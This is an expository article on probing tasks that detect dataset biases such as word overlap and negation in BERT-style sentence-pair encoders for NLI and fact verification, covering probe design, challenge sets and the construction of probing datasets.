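# Probing tasks that detect dataset bias in sentence-pair representations

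## What is a dataset bias, and what does a probe for one test?

A *dataset bias* is a regularity that links a surface feature of the input to the label in one dataset but does not decide the label in general. Language models that judge how one short text bears on another learn from large collections of labelled pairs, which contain such regularities by accident. For instance, when the second sentence only reuses words from the first, the label is usually "entailment". A probing task for dataset bias tests whether a model's internal encoding of the two sentences contains information about the surface feature. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the feature from the vectors of a trained model, whose own parameters stay fixed. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) introduced such probes for two well-known biases, word overlap and negation, in *Debiasing Methods in Natural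 Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*.

### Two tasks and three datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In a typical example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators labelled this pair as entailment.

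That pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers a photo caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. Workers wrote each hypothesis with its label already in mind, and most of the biases described below seem to start there. The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) has around 430,000 pairs and was built in much the same way. Its premises come from nine sources of written and spoken American English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024), so it covers a wider range of subjects than SNLI's photos of people and dogs.

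Fact verification has a similar form. The system receives a claim and some evidence, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. The standard dataset is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), with 185,445 claims. In an example from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a Wikipedia sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. Annotators drew claims from Wikipedia sentences, then altered them by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making them broader or narrower. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence looked for evidence and chose the label. The full FEVER task includes finding the evidence, but studies of bias usually provide it, which leaves a sentence-pair problem with the claim as the hypothesis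 and the evidence as the premise.

### How BERT reads a pair

BERT is a pre-trained language model that researchers fine-tune, or train further, for a specific task. It takes both sentences as one input. In *BERT* (2018), the sequence opens with a special classification token (CLS), and a separator token marks the boundary between the sentences. The input vector for each token is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for its sentence. The sequence then passes through a stack of self-attention layers, 12 in the smaller version of the model, where each token's vector can take in information from every other token. Words in the hypothesis therefore interact with words in the premise throughout the network.

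The last layer produces a vector at the position of the classification token, with 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model. This vector stands for the whole sequence, and a single classification layer turns it into a label. It is the *joint encoding* of the pair, and Mendelson and Belinkov feed its pooled form to their probes. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, so the vector comes to hold whatever helps predict the training labels, including accidental regularities. *BERT* cautions that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, because pre-training used it only to decide whether one passage follows another.

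An alternative design encodes each sentence separately and compares the two vectors afterwards. Neither vector alone can encode word overlap, because overlap depends on both sentences, so a probe given the two vectors would have to compare them itself. The hypothesis vector alone could still encode the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis.

There is some evidence that encoding the sentences separately also makes a model rely more on the hypothesis. In *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) shuffled SNLI's premises at test time so that they no longer matched their hypotheses. A recurrent network that encoded the sentences separately fell from 70% accuracy to 50%. ESIM, which models interactions between the two sentences, fell from 88% to 40.5%, closer to the 33% expected by chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers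 one pair of models and the separate encoder was much less accurate to begin with.

### Biases in the data

Word overlap is the easiest bias to see in an example. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) pair the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with two premises. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that treats full overlap as a sign of entailment gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

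Training would rarely penalize such a model for using the overlap rule. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first.

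The imbalance is even greater in SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, there are roughly 22 such pairs labeled entailment for every one with another label. They suspect that workers produced many entailments by deleting words from the caption. The rule is very reliable where it applies, but it applies to a small minority of pairs, since over nine in ten entailed hypotheses contain at least one new word.

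Negation is a different sort of cue, found within a single sentence. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how closely each is associated with one label, and found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* strongly indicate contradiction. Denying a caption is a quick way to write a false one. Román Jaimes (2025) reports in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in a hypothesis labeled contradiction. The association is weaker in MNLI, where Tan and colleagues put the odds of contradiction given "and never" at about 8 to 1.

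FEVER has the same habit under another label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ranked two-word phrases in the claims by local mutual information,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

where w is the phrase and l the label. The logarithm measures how far the phrase raises the probability of the label. The factor in front of it keeps rare phrases from filling the top of the list. For REFUTES, the top phrase was "did not": 83% of its occurrences in the training set fall in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims are refuted. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" behave alike. The pattern holds in the development set too (90% for "did not", where a third of the claims are refuted), so an ordinary evaluation rewards a model for having learned it. Thorne and colleagues had seen the danger coming. In trials,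 most of their annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not", and the team redesigned the annotation interface to highlight that word. Judging by the counts, the redesign did not cure the problem.

Overlap and negation are biases that one can name in advance. A more general symptom is that a classifier can often predict the label without seeing the premise or evidence, which should be impossible if the label depends on how the two texts relate. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the MNLI test set whose genres match the training data, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The same year, Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat this baseline on six of ten NLI datasets, as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts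 in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a BERT model that saw only the claim got 61.7% on FEVER, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Later work has repeated the test with newer models. In December 2025, Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) covered ten datasets in *PECO*, using the larger RoBERTa for most of them. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated it on FEVER. The table compares each single-sentence accuracy with the accuracy of the same architecture given both sentences.

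| Dataset | Model | Hypothesis or claim alone | Both sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ELECTRA-Small | 61.6% | 89.4% | Román Jaimes |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 71.6% | 90.6% | Saxon and colleagues |
| MNLI | RoBERTa-large | 59.8% | 88.3% | Saxon and colleagues |
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 61.5% | 88.9% | *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* |

SNLI scores vary by ten points depending on the classifier, and fastText does better than ELECTRA-Small. A single-sentence score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the label information in that sentence. The score also doesn't identify the cue the classifier used. Negation accounts for part of the score, but Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the words that best predict a label are infrequent and that workers used many different tricks. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long because workers added a purpose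 or a detail. Entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as *animal* and *outdoors*, both of which appear in the sample answer that SNLI's instructions gave to every worker ("There are animals outdoors").

Claim-only models might identify some false claims in FEVER using facts learned in pre-training rather than dataset bias. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy dropped only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random vectors, so world knowledge probably explains little of the claim-only success.

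Newer datasets still leak the label. Saxon and colleagues tested a version of SNLI generated to remove biases, and a model given only the hypothesis still reached 65.3% accuracy.

### Challenge sets

These counts show what a model could exploit. To test whether a model that receives both sentences does exploit it, researchers usually use a *challenge set*, a test set on which following the bias gives wrong answers.

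HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from McCoy and colleagues, tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates, and in every pair the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Half of the pairs are entailments. HANS also tests two narrower forms of this assumption separately. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced"). In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept"). McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four did well on MNLI's own test set but labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. On the pairs that are not entailments, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT did best of the four on the pairs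 that test only word overlap, but it got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and" and 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model uses the evidence when it judges a claim. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER and matched each with a new pair that has the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it, while the new pair has the claim that he is an American actor and invented evidence that supports that. Each claim contradicts the other's evidence, so swapping the evidence gives two more pairs with the opposite label. Doing this for all 239 gives 956 pairs. Every claim appears once with SUPPORTS and once with REFUTES, so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. BERT scored 86.2% on the supported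 and refuted claims in FEVER's development set but 58.3% on the newly written pairs. In a separate replication, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a drop from 85.6% to 55.1%.

Gururangan and colleagues built the *hard subsets* of SNLI and MNLI from the existing test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three NLI models they tried, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but 72.7% on its hard subset; on MNLI's matched test set, the scores were 77.0% and 64.1%. Mendelson and Belinkov use a hard subset of MNLI's development data made in the same way.

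Hard examples still contain bias, though. Removing all the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues raise this as an objection to filtering training data, and it seems to apply equally to the test subset, where a cue may well predict the wrong label.

The three kinds of set also test for different biases, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a model will score well on another. The hard subsets were selected using a classifier that had no access to the premises, so the selection did not take overlap into account. HANS tests for reliance on overlap and was not built to expose single-sentence cues. FEVER-Symmetric balances every word and phrase within the claim and within the evidence, but was not designed to balance cues in the relation between the two.

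### From predictions to representations

All of these sets score only the final label. But a fine-tuned BERT has an encoder, which turns the sentence pair into a vector, and a classification layer, which turns the vector into a label. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on HANS. The encoder may have stopped recording overlap, or it may record overlap as clearly as before while the classification layer gives it less weight. The predictions could be identical in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart with a challenge set.

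Mendelson and Belinkov raised this point about debiasing, which is training meant to stop a model's predictions from depending on a dataset bias. Researchers had judged debiasing methods by challenge sets, assuming that better answers there reflect sounder features inside the model. Testing that assumption requires a measurement on the vector itself.

To probe a trained model, the researcher removes its classification layer, runs a set of pairs through the encoder and stores the vector for each. A short program computes a property of each pair from the text, for example whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict that property from the vector, without adjusting the encoder, and measures how well it does on held-out pairs. The probe does not use the NLI labels, so both of McCoy's pairs about the actor and the judge count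 as full overlap, although only one is an entailment.

Before the procedure was used on biases, Adi and colleagues (2017) used it to test whether sentence vectors preserved a sentence's length, words and word order, and Conneau and colleagues (2018) extended it to a range of syntactic and semantic features. In such work a high score is usually a good sign, because it suggests that the encoder has learned something about language without being explicitly taught it. Mendelson and Belinkov kept the method but had the probe predict a bias: whether every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, or whether the hypothesis or claim contains a negative word from a fixed list.

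This change of property makes a high score harder to interpret. Overlap is a property of the two sentences, and encoding it is not a fault. The bias is the link between overlap and the label in the dataset. The probe measures only whether a simple classifier can detect overlap from the vector. A model could therefore label both of McCoy's pairs correctly even if a probe correctly detects full overlap from both vectors.

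## How is a known bias turned into a property that a probe can predict?

For a known bias, a short program computes a function of each sentence pair, and the probe must predict its value. Mendelson and Belinkov call this function the *probing property*. It should be true of the pairs to which the model's suspected shortcut applies, which can be hard to get right because even the treatment of a full stop can change which pairs count.

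### The formal frame

Write a sentence pair as x = (p, h), where p is the premise and h the hypothesis. A trained model f maps x to one of the task's labels. Mendelson and Belinkov split f into two stages:

f(x) = F(R(x)).

R is the encoder and F the classification layer. The probing property P is a separate function, from the text of a pair to a set of values that is usually just 0 and 1. Applying both R and P to every pair in a collection X gives the *probing dataset*:

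D_P = { (R(x), P(x)) : x ∈ X }.

The researcher trains a probe g on this dataset to predict P(x) from R(x). Mendelson and Belinkov use a linear probe throughout. For each possible value of P, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of R(x), then picks the value with the highest sum.

Because P depends only on the text, a researcher can keep the probe's targets fixed and change the model. An ordinary BERT and a debiased BERT produce different vectors for the same pair, but the probe's correct answer stays the same, so the two models can be compared. The drawback is that the method can only detect a bias that someone already knows about and has written a function for.

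### NegWords, Overlap and Subsequence

Mendelson and Belinkov define three properties. *NegWords* concerns negative words in the hypothesis or, in fact verification, in the claim:

P_neg(p, h) = 1 if h contains at least one word from the list V, and 0 otherwise.

V has 27 words: *no*, *not*, *nobody*, *never*, *nothing*, *none*, *empty*, *neither*, *cannot*, and 18 contractions that end in *n't*. *Empty* looks out of place among negations, but Poliak and colleagues had found it among the ten words that most strongly predict contradiction in SNLI. *Alone* was also in that top ten but is not in V.

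The other two properties compare the sentences with each other:

P_lex(p, h) = 1 if every word of h occurs in p, in any order, and 0 otherwise (*Overlap*);

P_sub(p, h) = 1 if h is a subsequence of p, and 0 otherwise (*Subsequence*).

The lexical overlap and subsequence properties correspond to heuristics that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS. HANS also tests the constituent heuristic, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Mendelson and Belinkov left it out because they considered it too rare in MNLI to build a probing dataset.

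That reason seems a little weak. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 1,062 pairs that fit the constituent heuristic and 1,346 that fit the subsequence heuristic, so constituent pairs are only slightly scarcer. The overlap between the two heuristics seems a better reason. Every constituent is also a subsequence, so about 79% of the subsequence pairs would have the value 1 for both properties, and a probe for one would be hard to distinguish from a probe for the other. A constituent property would also require a parser, whose mistakes would end up in the probe's targets.

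Subsequence and Overlap are nested in the same way, because a hypothesis copied from the premise contains only words from the premise. A probe might therefore do well on Subsequence just by detecting overlap.

### Five pairs worked through

The table gives all three properties for five pairs. Capitals and punctuation don't count. Overlap compares the sentences as sets of words, and Subsequence requires an unbroken stretch of the premise. The passive, the second pair and the fourth pair come from McCoy and colleagues, who took the fourth from MNLI. The pair about the hug is from SNLI, and *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) gives it as an example of full overlap. The double negation example is invented.

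| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | NegWords | Overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The young lady is giving the old man a hug. | The young man is giving the old man a hug. | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| This is not a contradiction. | This is a contradiction. | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
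| Every guest danced. | No guest did not dance. | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Turning a passive sentence into an active one keeps the meaning but changes the word order, so Overlap holds and Subsequence fails.

In the last pair, the two negations cancel out and the hypothesis follows from the premise, but NegWords is still 1. Mendelson and Belinkov list double negatives as a limitation of their method, though 1 seems to be the right value for a probe of bias. A model that relies on the presence of "no" and "not" would tend to label this pair a contradiction, and the property should be 1 wherever that shortcut applies, including where it gives the wrong answer.

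### How small choices change the property

Two groups can describe a property in almost the same words and still count very different numbers of pairs that have it. Half of the 18,542 training examples in Mendelson and Belinkov's probing dataset for Overlap on MNLI have the property, so they found 9,271 pairs with full overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 in the MNLI training set. For Subsequence, Mendelson and Belinkov found 2,716 pairs, and McCoy and colleagues found 1,346.

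For SNLI, the figures do roughly agree. The overlap shares that Gururangan and colleagues reported imply about 17,000 training pairs with full overlap, and Mendelson and Belinkov report 17,694.

The difference on MNLI probably comes from how the programs process the text. Mendelson and Belinkov do not specify in their paper how they split sentences into words, so their equations are not enough to rebuild the dataset. They released their code on GitHub (technion-cs-nlp/bias-probing), which is a better starting point than the equations for comparing new results with theirs.

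Punctuation alone could make a large difference. If a program splits sentences at spaces, the hypothesis in the passive example ends in "lawyer." with the full stop attached. This does not match "lawyer" in the premise, so Overlap becomes 0. Treating the full stop as a separate token fixes Overlap but not Subsequence. "The judges heard the actors ." is not an unbroken stretch of "The judges heard the actors resigned ." because "resigned" comes before the full stop. Unless the program removes final punctuation, Subsequence will hold only when the hypothesis matches the end of the premise.

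The way a tokenizer splits contractions affects both kinds of property. BERT's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t", and none of these pieces ends in *n't*. Applying V to BERT's tokens would therefore miss most of the list's contractions, so the program has to apply V to whole words. Other tokenizers split "don't" into "do" and "n't", which preserves the negation but can change Overlap. With that split, the premise "I don't care" contains every word of the hypothesis "I do care". If "don't" is kept whole, the premise doesn't contain "do" and Overlap is 0.

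When a hypothesis repeats a word, its Overlap label can depend on whether we compare sets or counts of words. In the hypothesis about the hug, "man" occurs twice, but it occurs only once in the premise. Mendelson and Belinkov write h ⊆ p, which, read literally, compares sets, so the pair has full overlap. If each word in the premise could match only one word in the hypothesis, nine of the ten hypothesis words would match and Overlap would be 0. The set version is probably closer to the shortcut in a model like BERT, where both occurrences of "man" can attend to the same word in the premise.

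The term "subsequence" is also ambiguous. In computer science, a subsequence may skip elements, so "This is a contradiction" is a subsequence of "This is not a contradiction". McCoy and colleagues define their heuristic in terms of contiguous subsequences, which excludes this pair. Mendelson and Belinkov write only "subsequence" in their equation, although they specify a contiguous one when they describe a similar feature for their bias-only model.

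Their dataset sizes suggest that they meant contiguous subsequences here too. SNLI's annotators seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, as in shortening "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" to "A little kid in blue sledding". Deletion keeps the remaining words in order, so a definition that allowed gaps should cover a large share of the pairs with full overlap. Yet only 2,219 of the 17,694 SNLI pairs, or one in eight, count as Subsequence.

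NegWords also ignores the premise. It is 0 when the premise is "This is not a contradiction" and the hypothesis leaves out the "not", even though that omission decides the label. It would be 1 for the premise "The shop never opened" and the hypothesis "The shop did not open", even though both are negated. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge this limitation and defend the definition as consistent with earlier findings, which tie the label to negative words in the hypothesis.

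But the definition leaves out the other negation shortcut that McCoy and colleagues described, in which a model predicts contradiction whenever the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none. A probe for that shortcut would need a property such as

P(p, h) = 1 if p contains a word from V and h does not, and 0 otherwise.

Unlike NegWords, this depends on both sentences. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test it.

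Other researchers use the same names for different properties. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, count a pair as overlapping if the two sentences share at least one word that is not a stop word (a very common word like "the"). All five pairs in the table would qualify, including the last, whose sentences share "guest". To detect negation, they use a dependency parser instead of a fixed list. The parser identifies the grammatical relations between words. A result about "overlap" or "negation" in one study may not apply to another.

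### Overlap as a matter of degree

Overlap is an all-or-nothing property, so it doesn't distinguish partial word overlap from none. The SNLI hypothesis "A woman wearing a blue shirt and green hat looks at the camera" has only one word, "wearing", that is not in its premise. Its Overlap value is 0, the same as for "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", which share no words with their premises.

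Rajaee and colleagues use a graded measure instead, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap(p, h) = |h ∩ p| / |h|.

The overlap score again depends on how repeated words are counted. Rajaee and colleagues give an overlap of 1/14 for the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". The only shared word is "a", which occurs twice in the hypothesis. Comparing distinct words would give 1/13, and checking each of the hypothesis's 14 words would give 2/14. Their figure is right if each word in the premise can match only once, but that rule would give the pair about the hug an overlap of 9/10, and they list it as 1. The discrepancies are tiny, but the second one determines whether a pair counts as full overlap.

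Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, sorted into seven bins spanning the full range of overlap. They call the binned data a probing dataset, but they scored the models' predictions and did not train a probe on the vectors. The table shows percent accuracy separately for entailment and non-entailment pairs.

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
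|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The familiar bias towards entailment is almost entirely confined to full overlap. When the hypothesis has even one or two words that are not in the premise, BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs rises from 13.3% to 83.0%. This is good support for Mendelson and Belinkov's strict definition, since the models' behavior changes at exactly the point where their property switches from 0 to 1.

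When overlap is low but not zero, BERT errs in the opposite direction, recognizing only 55.5% of entailments but classifying 96.7% of the other pairs correctly. Rajaee and colleagues call this the *reverse word-overlap bias*, a tendency to reject entailment when the sentences share few words. They find the same association between low overlap and non-entailment in the SNLI and MNLI data.

Some of the drop may come from differences in difficulty rather than a learned shortcut. An entailment with almost no shared words is a paraphrase or a generalization, and working out that a flat surface could be a table is harder than matching words. A low-overlap pair that is not an entailment is often about something else (a woman holding a bird, a woman beating eggs) and easy to reject. The accuracies alone cannot separate the two causes.

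Debiasing methods that work at the top of the range did not help at the bottom. Rajaee and colleagues tried three of them:

- fine-tuning for 20 epochs instead of three;
- further training on "forgettable" examples, which a simple word-averaging model never learned or learned once and then forgot;
- product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions with those of a deliberately weak model during training.

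On the HANS pairs that are not entailments, these methods raised BERT's accuracy from 29.3% to 32.6%, 55.9% and 62.2%, respectively. On low-overlap pairs, all three did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

Rajaee and colleagues also looked for the origin of the bias. They turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task to test BERT without fine-tuning, and found no preference for either label. A few labeled examples were enough to make the model lean towards entailment, and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented this. So the link between overlap and the label seems to come from the task data. A pre-trained encoder may still contain information about overlap itself, which is what a probe would measure.

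The standard Overlap probe is of little use for studying the reverse bias because it puts low and moderate overlap in the same class. A researcher could instead train the probe to predict the overlap bin, or to separate pairs below a threshold such as 0.2 from the rest. Either probe might show whether a debiased encoder still distinguishes low overlap, which the Overlap and Subsequence probes cannot show.

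### Predicting the label from one sentence

NegWords covers only a few of the cues that a hypothesis can contain. Huang and Zhu searched for cues automatically. They scored each word by how unevenly the labels are distributed among the pairs that contain it, and lowered the score if this distribution differed between the training and test sets. In SNLI, the top five words were "sleeping", "no", "because", "friend" and "movie", and only "no" is in V. In MNLI, they were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything". The first three are in V, and the other two often occur with a negation.

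Writing a separate property for each such cue would be an endless job. The alternative is to use the task label y itself as the target and give the probe a representation of the hypothesis alone:

D = { (R(h), y) }.

This differs from Mendelson and Belinkov's framework because annotators supply y, which no program can compute from the text. It tests for bias because it leaves out the premise, as hypothesis-only classifiers do.

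Classifiers that try to predict the label from the hypothesis alone also came to be used in training. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes an NLI model with such a classifier added as an adversary. *HypoNLI* (2020) applies a similar design to InferSent, a recurrent network that encodes the two sentences separately. The adversary learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, while reversed gradients train the hypothesis encoder to make that prediction harder. At the same time, the main classifier keeps training the encoder to do NLI.

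The adversary's own accuracy is a poor measure of what remains in the vector, because the encoder was trained against that particular classifier and a new one might succeed where it fails. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore freezes the trained encoder, trains 20 freshly initialized classifiers on its vectors, and reports the highest accuracy. The maximum is a sensible choice for testing whether any classifier can still recover the label, although the best of 20 runs partly reflects luck.

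BERT's joint encoding does not fit this procedure, because its vectors mix both sentences. Saxon and colleagues got around this by taking a model trained on pairs and giving it a single sentence, the one that annotators had written. They collected the vectors just before the final classifier, reduced them to 30 dimensions and grouped them into 50 clusters. For each cluster i, they measured how far its mix of labels departs from the mix in the whole test set:

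s_i = (1/3) · Σ_j ( P(Y = j) − P(Y = j | cluster i) )²,

where j runs over the three labels. Their PECO score summarizes what share of the clusters exceeds each possible threshold on s_i, and a higher score means that sentences with the same label lie closer together.

SNLI scored 14.0 and FEVER 14.3, while MNLI's two test sets scored 6.5 and 7.5. The method needs no trained probe, but its encoder was trained only on sentence pairs, so the vectors it computes for one sentence alone may not resemble what it encodes when the other is present.

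A label probe can detect cues that nobody has thought of, so a low score rules out more than a low score on NegWords does. However, it cannot detect overlap, and a high score does not show which cue the probe used. A high score is also not clear evidence of a fault in the encoder. The words in SNLI's hypotheses often reveal the label, so a label probe will probably succeed on an encoder that merely preserves those words.

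### Targets for fact verification

Mendelson and Belinkov built NegWords datasets from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, but Overlap and Subsequence datasets only from SNLI and MNLI. NegWords suits FEVER because "did not" is the phrase most closely associated with refuted claims there. However, V was designed for single words, so it has no entry for "yet to", "refused to" or "failed to", which Schuster and colleagues found to behave the same way. A claim that an actor refused to appear in a film therefore counts as free of negative words. Adding these phrases to the function would be easy, but it would make the results harder to compare with those for NLI.

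Predicting the label from the claim alone would cover those phrases without a list of them, and claim-only classifiers have already shown that claims contain many cues to the label.

Overlap is harder to justify, although it is as easy to compute for a claim and its evidence as for a hypothesis and a premise. FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by swapping one entity for another. The claim then contains a name that the evidence lacks, and that name may be why the evidence refutes the claim, so a model that reacts to it is not necessarily using a shortcut. Before probing for overlap in FEVER, a researcher would need counts like those of McCoy and colleagues for MNLI, showing how often overlap occurs with each label and how often it would predict the wrong one. The graded version is the better starting point, because the strict version treats a claim that overlaps fully except for one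 swapped name the same as a claim with no overlap.

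## How is the probing dataset built, and what can go wrong in it?

To build a probing dataset, Mendelson and Belinkov check every pair in SNLI, MNLI or FEVER for the property and keep all the pairs that have it (the positives). They then draw an equal number of negatives from the remaining pairs, which outnumber the positives in every dataset. They do this separately for the original training, validation and test sets, so each pair stays in its original set.

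For Subsequence on MNLI, 2,716 of the 392,702 training pairs are positives. Drawing 2,716 negatives from the other 389,986 gives a training set of 5,432 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs in each of the seven datasets.

| Property | Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegWords | SNLI | 25,104 | 484 | 456 |
| NegWords | MNLI | 126,232 | 3,180 | 3,246 |
| NegWords | FEVER | 19,874 | 2,180 | none |
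| Overlap | SNLI | 35,388 | 734 | 732 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 18,542 | 518 | 464 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 4,438 | 234 | 226 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 5,432 | 202 | 154 |

FEVER has no test set, so Mendelson and Belinkov report results on its validation set and don't tune any hyperparameters on it. However, they stop training a probe when its validation accuracy stops improving. They therefore seem to use the same FEVER pairs to choose when to stop training and to measure the probe's accuracy, which would make the reported accuracies slightly too high. Setting aside some training pairs as a test set would avoid this.

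When the probing dataset keeps the original splits, the test pairs are new to both the encoder and the probe. The training pairs are new to the probe, but the encoder has already been fine-tuned on their labels. This matters more for compression, the other measure of how easily a probe can extract the property, than for accuracy, because compression is computed on the training pairs and accuracy on the test pairs.

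One of the table's counts for SNLI looks odd. Every subsequence pair also has full overlap, and subsequence pairs make up one in eight of the full-overlap pairs in the training set but almost one in three in the validation and test sets (117 of 367 and 113 of 366). That gap is far too large to be chance, and Mendelson and Belinkov don't comment on it. If their program missed some subsequence pairs in the training set, those pairs went into the pool of negatives, but even 4,000 of them would be less than 1% of that pool. The effect is probably small, though anyone reusing the dataset should recount.

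### What balancing does

Without balancing, a probe's accuracy would mostly reflect how rare the property is. Only 0.7% of MNLI's training pairs are subsequences, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.3% of the time without using the vectors. About 16% of the hypotheses contain a word from the NegWords list, so the same probe would score about 84% on that task. Balancing the classes lowers its score to 50% on both tasks.

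Compression has the same problem. It divides a benchmark of one bit per pair by the number of bits per pair needed to transmit the property values using the probe. For a property as rare as Subsequence, knowing only its frequency reduces the bits needed to 0.06 per pair, a compression of about 17. The highest compression that Mendelson and Belinkov report for any model on balanced data is 6.7.

Balancing the probing dataset separates how common a bias is in the original dataset from how easily a probe can read it from the vectors. It does not undo the effect of frequency on the encoder, which learned from the full, unbalanced data. It also makes the probe look more useful than it would be on ordinary text. If a probe correctly classifies 91% of subsequence pairs and 91% of other pairs, only about 7% of the pairs it flags in MNLI's natural mix would actually be subsequence pairs.

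In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) varied the class balance of several probing datasets and found that it mattered less than other design choices. This finding may not extend to subsequences in MNLI, where the ratio is 144 to 1, because the most lopsided probing dataset they list has a ratio of 6 to 1.

Mendelson and Belinkov found nearly four times as many Overlap pairs in MNLI as McCoy and colleagues did. Balancing can't explain the gap, because it discards only negatives. Both groups have released code, so running the two programs on the same file should show whether the gap comes from how they treat punctuation and contractions.

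If the larger set of Overlap positives contains the smaller one, McCoy and colleagues did not count about three quarters of its pairs. Their figures for how often overlap occurs with entailment may not hold for those pairs.

### The task label as a shortcut for the probe

The most serious confound is the task label. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to produce a vector from which a single layer can predict the label, and the probe receives the same vector. A linear probe can therefore recover the model's predicted label about as well as the model's own classification layer can. The property is a bias because it correlates with the label, so a probe could score well above chance on Overlap by recovering the predicted label, without detecting any overlap.

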